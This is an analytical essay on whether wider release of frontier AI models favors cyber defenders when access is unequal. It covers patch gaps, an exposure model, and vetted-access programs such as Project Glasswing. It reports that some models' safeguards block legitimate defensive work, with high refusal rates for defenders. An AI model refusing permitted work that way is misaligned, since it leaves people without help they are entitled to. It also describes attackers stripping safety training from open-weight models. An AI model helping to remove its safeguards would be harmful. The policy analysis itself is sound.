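# Does the defense argument survive unequal access to frontier AI models?

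## The defense argument and its assumption of equal access

The defense argument is that spreading AI capability is tolerable, or even beneficial, because defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. It comes up mostly in disputes over how widely companies should release their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that can find weaknesses in software will help criminals and hostile governments break into computers. Proponents reply that the people who write and run the software can use the same model to find and repair those weaknesses.

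The defense argument assumes access parity, meaning that attackers and defenders can use equally capable models at the same time and on similar terms. Often they cannot, because developers reserve some models for approved users, attackers strip the protections from others, and a large company can afford to run a model far more often than a small hospital can. These inequalities may weaken or strengthen the defense argument, depending on whether they favor attackers or defenders.

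Researchers call what is at stake the offense-defense balance. The term comes from military and strategic studies, where it refers to the relative investment each side needs to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). In computer security, it means how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Nobody has measured this well. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude, and suggests asking instead which way AI shifts the balance. The defense argument depends only on the answer to that narrower question.

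### Why cybersecurity is the main test

Proponents have also applied the argument to biology and terrorism, but the evidence is richest in cybersecurity. Lohn expects AI to have some of its earliest and largest effects there. Because the field is entirely digital, developers can generate useful training data from ordinary operations, experiments, or simulated battles in which an AI system fights itself.

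Cybersecurity is also a fairly favorable case for the defense argument. Attackers and defenders search the same code for the same mistakes, and once a program's owner fixes a mistake, attackers can no longer exploit it. Biology lacks this symmetry, because someone who knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not necessarily know how to make a vaccine, let alone produce and distribute one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If the defense argument fails in cybersecurity, it will be hard to support elsewhere, but success there would be little evidence that it holds in biology.

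### The life of a software flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake, such as failing to check how much data a program will accept. It may go unnoticed for years before somebody finds it. An attacker who finds it writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the software's owner does not permit. A friendly researcher who finds it reports it to the software's maker, who writes, tests and publishes a fix (a "patch"). The flaw remains on the machines of everyone who runs the software until they install the patch.

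Publishing a fix is risky because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maker repaired. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public and its reaching users' machines. Roll-out time is the average time that owners take to install a published fix on an affected machine. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Part of the delay arises because staff must test a patch and resolve any conflicts with other software. The same survey found research on using AI to write patches but none on using it to deploy them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model does not by itself make it possible for a hospital to switch off a scanner for an update.

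Attackers have an advantage in this sequence because they can stop once the exploit works, while defenders have to get through every remaining stage. The exception is a flaw that the maker catches before release. No customer is running the faulty version yet, so no one has to install a patch and there is no patch gap. This is why proponents put so much weight on checking software before it ships.

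### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who runs a capable model can use it to find flaws in software, whatever that person intends.
2. Defenders have models comparable to those that attackers have.
3. Defenders can act on what they find, by writing fixes and installing them before attackers exploit the flaws.
4. Defenders also start with advantages that owe nothing to AI. They own the code, they outnumber attackers, and they can check software before releasing it.
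5. So wider access to AI capability does not favor attack.

Few people dispute that attackers and defenders can use the same tools. Guo and colleagues call defensive abilities that attackers can repurpose "equivalence classes," and their examples cover most security work. Penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points, produces ready-made attack plans. Analyzing the cause of a crash helps turn the crash into an exploit. Even software that configures computers automatically could help an intruder install malicious programs. But dual use doesn't show which side gains more, so the defense argument depends on the advantages defenders are supposed to start with.

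Lohn collected nine advantages for defenders from the literature, along with nine for attackers. Defenders decide how their networks are laid out and can watch almost anything that happens on them. When one defender discovers an attack technique, others can learn of it quickly, often through automatic updates. Defenders can also use as much computing power as they can afford. A company can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, whereas an intruder would risk detection by scanning it inside the network or sending it elsewhere to be scanned. Defenders lose this last advantage with open-source code, which attackers can download and study on their own computers. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose the target and the time. They also face less bureaucracy and do not have to keep anyone's services running. Lohn does not try to work out which set of advantages is greater,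 and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

Even with equal models, the outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether the flaws run out. Lohn writes that it is common wisdom that the best attackers will breach any target if they have enough time, which implies that expert-level AI attackers would often succeed even against expert-level AI defenders. That inference assumes a large supply of undiscovered flaws and techniques. If defenders can use AI to find and fix most of them, or to write more software that they can prove secure, even a superhuman attacker might have little left to exploit. Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more in the short term, with the balance perhaps tipping toward defenders after a coordinated effort. Their forecast drew on models much weaker than today's, but stronger models do not remove the dual-use problem, and they speed up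 repair only where someone can carry it out.

### Closed and open-weight models

Defenders' access to comparable models depends largely on how developers release them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor their use and restrict or withdraw their access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it.

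The difference matters most for the safeguards developers use to try to prevent misuse: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Anthropic, which screens queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model comes without such filters, and the developer cannot take it back. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors more caution.

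Closed weights do not guarantee control, however. Lohn points out that a developer may have too many users and requests to police, and that customers it turns away may find a less scrupulous provider.

### How proponents have put it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an early and blunt version of the defense argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). Of five commonly cited risks from AI, he accepted only that it would make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He thought a ban was hopeless because AI is "math and code" and only a totalitarian government could suppress it. He proposed enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and using the same AI capabilities to help the people whose job is prevention.

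Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen gave a reason to expect equal access. He argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to the largest possible market, so competition drives prices down until everyone has it. This forecast has held up fairly well for chatbots but less well for hacking ability, because some developers now restrict that on purpose. Beside the passage on defensive uses, Jacobs asked who would do the work, given Andreessen's dislike of regulation. Andreessen did call on governments to join the private sector in building defenses, but that doesn't settle who would install the fixes at a small clinic.

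Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the parity assumption explicit in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power can restrain bad actors with less. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that he now saw a need to be selective because of the risks of superintelligence.

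Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, supports the defense argument only with a qualification. His philosophy of "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, calls for building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power (Buterin, 2025). He does not assume that AI will do this on its own. In a world that favors attack, he argues, spreading AI widely while neglecting defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking permanent control. Buterin wants tools that are naturally better at protecting than destroying. Air filters and vaccines plausibly qualify, but this is less obvious for a model that finds software flaws for anyone who asks.

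The security researcher Joshua Saxe made a current version of the argument on July 1, 2026, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe (2026) writes that defenders can use the same models as attackers to fix bugs before release or before anyone exploits them, and that defenders have greater numbers, "far more GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) and control of the software under attack. He also argues that defenders should be eager to adopt AI because they are losing, while skilled and well-funded attackers have less reason to change their methods because they can already get into any organization they choose by traditional means. As evidence, he notes that attackers have had AI tools for social engineering (tricking people into granting access) for a few years without revolutionizing their operations.

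Slow uptake of AI for writing deceptive messages is weak evidence of how quickly attackers would take up a tool that finds and exploits flaws. The incentive argument is also hard to reconcile with hospitals that need more than a year to deploy a fix, since they already had good reasons to hurry. Saxe himself concedes that comparable models are not enough when he writes that what matters is who adopts the capabilities, how, and how fast.

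### The parity version and the advantage version

Zuckerberg's letter and Saxe's post point to two different arguments that often share a name. In the parity version, equal tools are enough for defenders because they have other advantages. *開放權重之爭* ("The dispute over open weights"), a post by knightmare (2026) on a Taiwanese developers' forum, reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed a joint statement making a similar argument. The companies argued that defenders need capabilities close to those of attackers to test and patch their systems. The post also notes that hardware and cloud companies earn money when more people run open models, and that closed developers profit from charging for access.

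In the advantage version, defenders should have better tools than attackers, or get them sooner. OpenAI took this position in October 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Guo and colleagues likewise recommend early and differential access for defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) turns the idea into a policy framework with three approaches: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default. It also distinguishes among defenders, from "keystone" organizations to critical ones whose security is still immature.

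Saxe draws on both versions. He wants frontier closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and abuse detection, and he also wants defenders to have "an unfair advantage". These aims are compatible if, as he thinks, attackers avoid closed models for fear of detection. He also favors stronger American open-weight models, mainly because he fears that democracies will otherwise come to run their computer systems on models under Chinese control.

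Unequal access can count against the parity version of the argument and in favor of the advantage version. Suppose a developer gives a new model only to a hundred software companies for six months. Access is no longer equal, and a small firm outside the group may be worse off than before if attackers obtain something similar. Under the advantage version, however, this is the intended result, provided that the hundred companies use the six months well. The arrangement requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. Buterin objects to this kind of arrangement because he wants protection that does not assume "the good guys" are in charge.

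### Five things that can be unequal

Access can be unequal in capability, timing, permission, computing budget and ability to act. These inequalities often occur together, but they do not always favor the same side.

The most familiar kind of unequal access is a gap in capability, where one side's model can do things that the other's cannot. The size of the gap matters less than whether the task requires the stronger model. Lohn observes that a better model brings no benefit if the task is simple enough for an inferior one. A weaker model may even have the advantage if speed is decisive and it is faster, or if it is cheap enough to use in bulk.

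The defenders' lead is how long defenders have a capability before attackers have a comparable one. It depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a comparable open-weight model. Saxe puts this lag at only a few months.

Two people can also have the same model but different permission to use it. A thief and an engineer testing a repair may make identical requests for an exploit, so safeguards can block both. According to knightmare, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly ran into this problem while investigating a security incident in 2026. Commercial models could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack, so it turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Saxe notes that attackers can remove the safety training from open-weight models and train them further for offense. Restrictions meant for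 everyone may therefore mainly limit the defenders who obey them.

Each side's computing budget determines how many times it can run a model and on how much code. Defenders as a group may have a far larger budget than attackers, but the maintainers of one small program may have very little, and an attacker can concentrate on that program.

The last inequality, in ability to act, has little to do with the model. Trailing-edge organizations have old systems and few security staff, and they are slow to adopt new defenses and install fixes. According to Lohn, small and medium-sized organizations with limited means make up much of the critical infrastructure sectors. Lohn also thinks widely available expert-level AI could let them harden their systems as well as the best-defended large companies do, which is the most hopeful reading of the defense argument. But a hospital could have the best model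 on the day of its release, with full permission to use it and an ample budget, and still be running the flawed software a year later.

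## A simple model of when a head start helps

Suppose a developer gives software companies a powerful model several months before attackers have anything comparable. The companies search their code, repair the flaws they find and publish the fixes. How much safer this makes their customers depends on whether the repaired flaws include the ones attackers would have found, and on how many machines have installed the fixes by the time attackers catch up.

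### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts by the same factor. Their model of software flaws treats everyone with an interest in repairing a program as a single defender. It measures the attacker's success by the number of "zero days", flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not.

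Let N be the number of flaws in the software, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two searches are independent, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. The turning point is the same if the defender always puts in four times the attacker's effort, but the peak number of expected zero days is a quarter as high.

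When both sides put in little effort, they seldom find the same flaw, so the attacker can still use most of what it finds. When both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A complete wall is much more than twice as valuable as half of one, because an invader can go around half a wall.

It is hard to tell which side of the turning point defenders are on today. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software vulnerabilities, reports that between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. The age of the code is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2 to 3% of the others. Defenders are evidently finding flaws they had missed for years, but no one can conclude that the supply is running low until reports decline.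 Earlier estimates of depletion have been too optimistic. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) predicted how quickly flaws in the OpenBSD operating system would run out, but a later analysis with more data found that the decline began later and was slower.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that new features, vendors' updates and sometimes even repairs replenish the supply of flaws. Its main objection to the scaling argument is that many companies do not increase their defensive effort when attackers increase theirs. For those companies, D stays low while A rises, so they never reach the turning point.

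### How often two searchers find the same flaw

How much a defender's fixes hinder an attacker depends on how many of the same flaws they both find. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100 at random, they will have one in common on average, and the attacker can still use the other 99. If only 200 flaws are easy enough to find and each side finds 100 of those at random, they will have about 50 in common.

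Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that real software resembles the first case. On this view, attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching does little to reduce the attacker's stock of flaws. Ozment replied with data from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, in which the company credited more than one discoverer for just under 8% of flaws.

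Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 2,600 flaws, most of them severe, and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. These figures probably understate the overlap, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public. However, the figures mostly measure how often two friendly researchers find the same flaw. A RAND Corporation study they cite is closer to the question because it used a private collection of zero days. Other people publicly disclosed only 5.76% of those within a year. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred secret flaws would lose about six a year to other people's discoveries.

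Searching can still be worthwhile when the rate of overlap is low, since defenders can concentrate on flaws that others are likely to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox were to find. It concluded that finding and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find flaws.

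AI seems to have increased the overlap. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April, the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had grown from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. He said that most were correct and that duplicates now arrived every day, which had "never happened before". Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, saw independent groups using AI report the same flaw while it was still under embargo, when those who know of a flaw keep it secret. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication", and Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new kernel documentation that describes several researchers finding the same bugs with AI, "often on the same day". None of these people counted how many AI-found flaws had only one discoverer, so their accounts show that duplicates have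 become common but don't give a rate.

Controlled tests suggest that models agree closely on easy flaws and much less on hard ones. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, on files containing 95 published flaws that an AI system had discovered. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 of the others. Most of the 21 were in web applications, while nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. One attempt by each of four models found slightly more flaws than four attempts by the best model. An attacker who uses a different model from the defender's, or tries more often, will therefore find some flaws that the defender missed.

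The same model does not always find the same flaws either. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), between 35% and 83% of the flaws found across two identical runs appeared in both, depending on the model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models were more consistent on flaws that a conventional scanner had also detected. Of those they found at least once, 85% appeared in all five identical scans, compared with 14% of the additional problems the models reported.

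The comparison between models and people may matter most for the defense argument. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 programs for bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers had fixed over the following 18 months. No model found more than 21% of those bugs, although most of the models' other findings were real bugs. Among bugs of the same type, runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. If security flaws follow the same pattern, maintainers working without AI will seldom fix the flaws an attacker's model would find, while a defender with a similar model will fix them much more often. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries more alike, and calculated that this would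 favor the defender.

### Attack and defense on the same machines

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, defenders can find and repair a flaw and still fail to protect the machine. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Cybersecurity AI* when they had AI agents attack and defend at the same time.

They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrative control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's network address.

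| Outcome | Team runs out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in (p = 0.019). But the defending agents often changed unrelated settings and interrupted the machine's services. When a repair counted as a success only if all services kept running, the defenders' advantage disappeared.

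Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity and as evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers. The sample is too small to establish either. On the strictest measure of defense, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. The measures are also asymmetric, since repairing one flaw is easier than closing every way in. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the time limit cut short attacks that needed several steps. Only one attacker took complete control of a machine.

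The experiment made conditions equal by removing most of the inequalities that matter outside it. Both sides got the same model at the same time. The defender looked after a single machine and could change it immediately, without publishing a fix for attackers to study or waiting for thousands of customers to install it. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture slow real-world patching, and they propose test environments with staged roll-outs and software conflicts.

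### Adding published fixes to the model

The model below adds the step that the experiment lacked. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Publishing a fix protects the machines that install it and endangers the rest. Four quantities determine which effect is larger:

- p is the share of flaws that defenders find and publish fixes for before attackers gain the capability.
- q is the share of machines that have installed those fixes on the day attackers gain it.
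- r is the share of unfound flaws that attackers then find for themselves.
- s is the share of fixed flaws that attackers can exploit after reading the fix. It is larger than r because the fix points to the faulty code, and current models are good at following the pointer.

Exposure is the chance that attackers can use a given flaw on a given machine. On the day they gain the capability, it is

r(1 − p) + sp(1 − q)

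The first term covers flaws that defenders missed, and is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula written in shares. The second covers flaws that defenders fixed, on machines that have not installed the fix. If defenders had not searched early at all, exposure would simply be r. Subtracting one from the other shows that early search lowers exposure by

p × [r − s(1 − q)]

This is positive only if q is greater than 1 − r/s.

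Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, with p = 0.6, r = 0.1 and s = 0.8. Without early search, attackers find 100 flaws and can use them on every machine, so total exposure is 100. With early search, defenders fix 600 flaws and miss 400, of which attackers find 40. Attackers also learn to exploit 480 of the 600 fixed flaws, but only on machines without the fix. If half the machines have the fix, the 480 count as 240 flaws that work everywhere, and total exposure is 280. If 95% have it, they count as 24, and total exposure is 64. Exposure is the same with or without early search when 87.5% of machines have the fix (q = 0.875).

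| Share of machines with the fix (q) | Exposure if defenders find 60% of flaws | Exposure if defenders find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 370 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 190 |
| 0.875 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 46 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |

The break-even point does not depend on p. If nothing else changes, giving defenders a better flaw-finding model raises p, which helps when most machines are up to date and does harm on that day when they are not.

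The evidence on overlap suggests that attackers are more likely to find the flaws defenders found than the ones defenders missed, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose that 90 of the 100 flaws attackers would have discovered are among the 600 that defenders repaired. Attackers then find only ten of the unrepaired flaws, and exposure at q = 0.95 falls from 64 to 34. The break-even point drops from 87.5% of machines patched to about 81%. If all 100 were among the 600, it would still be about 79%. Overlap therefore makes a defender's search much more valuable once people have installed the fixes, but most machines still need them for the search to reduce exposure.

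### How long the lead has to be

The break-even share can be turned into a time by assuming a pattern for the roll-out. The simplest is exponential, in which each unpatched machine has the same chance of installing the fix on any given day. If the mean roll-out time is T days, the share of machines with the fix after t days is 1 − e^(−t/T). Setting this equal to 1 − r/s gives the time that must pass between publishing the fix and attackers gaining the capability:

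t = T × ln(s/r)

With the values above, ln(s/r) is about 2.08. A mean roll-out time of 60 days therefore requires a head start of about 125 days, and a mean of 180 days requires about 374. Hospital systems that take 471 days on average would need 979 days, or more than two and a half years.

The defenders' lead has to be longer than this, because that period begins only when the fix is public. If companies spend three months finding flaws and testing repairs, even the 60-day case requires a lead of about seven months. Saxe estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by only a few months, which would not be enough.

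Better attackers shorten the required time. If they can find 40% of unfound flaws without help, a published fix reveals less to them. The break-even share falls to one half, and with a 60-day mean the required time falls to 42 days. This isn't good news for defenders, because exposure without early search would rise from 100 to 400. But the case for withholding fixes does weaken as attackers' models improve.

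Real roll-outs don't follow an exponential curve exactly. Suppose half the machines take ten days on average to install a fix and the other half take 110. The mean is still 60 days, but the required time rises from 125 days to about 152 because the slow half takes so long to patch. If more than one machine in eight never installs the fix, no lead is long enough to reach the break-even point in the example. An organization that patches within days may still gain from early search even when the average customer is worse off.

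### What a snapshot leaves out

The formula treats all flaws as equal, although some give complete control of a machine and others are useful only in combination. Stuxnet, the attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days. The formula also counts all the flaws attackers could exploit, which far outnumber the ones they do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If a machine has ten of the flaws in the example, each independently usable with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Early search at q = 0.95 reduces the probability for each flaw to 0.064, which still leaves a 48% chance that at least one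 works.

Defenders can sometimes avoid publishing anything that attackers could read. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix every server at once, so q is 1 and only the 40 flaws that defenders missed remain. A maker of closed software can include a security fix in a larger update without describing it, which lowers s. This is harder for open-source projects because anyone can read their changes. Keeping a flaw secret until people are ready to install the fix also works less well when several researchers find it in the same week. In the discussion that Lang joined, another participant argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

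The four quantities may also affect one another. For example, publishing 600 fixes at once could overwhelm the people who install them, so that a higher p leads to a lower q. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this congestion as a queue of flaws waiting for limited defensive staff, with each open flaw attracting more attackers the longer it waits. An average patch time does not show either effect. An earlier paper, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), found that if AI speeds up both sides equally, the typical number of open flaws does not change. But if everything happens four times as fast, successful attacks also come four times as often.

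The model's most important omission is time, and accounting for it favors early search. The snapshot records exposure on a single day, but flaws that nobody repairs stay open, while exposure from published fixes shrinks as machines install them. In the unfavorable case where only half the machines have the fix when attackers catch up, and the mean roll-out time is 60 days, the 240 units of exposure from published fixes add up to 14,400 flaw-days as they fade over the following months. One flaw-day is one flaw usable on every machine for one day. If defenders had waited and published the same 600 fixes on the day attackers caught up, the total would have been 28,800. If defenders had never looked, attackers would have kept the 60 flaws they found among those 600, which would have added up to 14,400 flaw-days after 240 days. Early search can therefore raise exposure on the day attackers catch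 up and still reduce it over the following year, provided that attackers would otherwise have gone on using those flaws undetected for long enough.

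## Closed models reserved for vetted defenders

A developer can give defenders a head start by keeping a new model closed and letting only approved people use its full hacking abilities. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted this approach, known as vetted access, for their strongest security models. Anthropic began with about 50 organizations it selected, while OpenAI invited thousands of people to apply. Anthropic has since widened its program and OpenAI has reserved its newest models for fewer customers, so the two programs are now more alike than they were in the spring.

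### How vetted access works

Someone has to decide which defenders get access. Anthropic chose its first partners itself, whereas OpenAI takes applications from individuals, companies and governments. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they intend to do, how risky that is, and how much they could strengthen security for others. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

When a developer approves a defender, it lifts some of the model's safeguards for that account. A closed model typically has separate software that screens requests for help with hacking, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. The developer can switch off the screening for an approved account, but it has to train another version of the model to remove most of the trained refusals.

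OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much this second step matters. The company tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5% of them with the usual screening and only 2.0% without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, responded to 95.0%. The test measured how often a model complied and did not check whether its answers worked.

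Defenders who get only the first step can still review code, analyze malicious programs and check that a repair works. In OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. A company that wants to find mistakes in its own software may therefore lose little without the specialized model, while a firm that breaks into clients' systems to test them loses much more.

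Approved users also accept closer supervision. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their activity and has them attest that their work is authorized. Since September 2026 it has required individual users to log in with a hardware security key. Customers who use its most powerful security model through the API must connect from approved IP addresses. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models, to help manage malicious activity.

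### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let selected organizations search important software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

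In May OpenAI followed Anthropic and began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and a source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)). From then on, the defenders' lead depended on both companies' controls.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic looked for organizations whose code would be catastrophic to compromise (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers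 would probably need the most advanced capabilities. By that estimate, the roughly 200 organizations then in the program were well under 1% of those likely to need them.

A week later Anthropic split its next model into two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

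Fable 5's safeguards block its response when a user asks for something risky in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Fortune (2026) reported that in most cases the older, less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a message about the switch. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on defenders, because most people who use a general model are not doing security work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for many defenders across frontier models. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a government-ordered suspension in June, it acknowledged that the safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

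Anthropic's next expansion, on August 21, gave more people the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious user can steer a model toward harm only by giving it instructions, so someone who receives a finished repair or a security alert has no way to ask for an exploit. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into tools their customers already use.

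This arrangement also carries some risk, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits, and anyone can copy open-source code and present it as their own. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, so the product's safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can enforce that limit.

The August announcement included a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in Claude usage credits. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so other projects can copy it, and trying designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic started with a few large pilot grants. Its Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its weaker models, and the company also planned to extend the program to Mythos-class models.

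### From possible flaws to fixes

Glasswing has two separate sets of results. The first covers flaws that partners found in their own software. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. The update gave no total for flaws the partners had fixed.

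The other set covers open-source software that Anthropic searched itself, with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) tracks these flaws on a public dashboard, which gave the following figures on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
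| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed about 12% of them. In May, when Lang posted the dashboard's figures to a security mailing list, the company had reported 1,596 and maintainers had fixed 97, or 6%. The share fixed had since doubled, but the number without a fix had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these flaws were reported recently, and some reports sent without outside review are probably wrong. The count of fixes also excludes any that Anthropic doesn't know about.

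More than 4,000 confirmed flaws had not been reported to maintainers after review, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about, so finding these flaws has not yet added to the defenders' lead. Attackers have no published fixes to study, but an attacker who later gets a similar model could find many of the same flaws.

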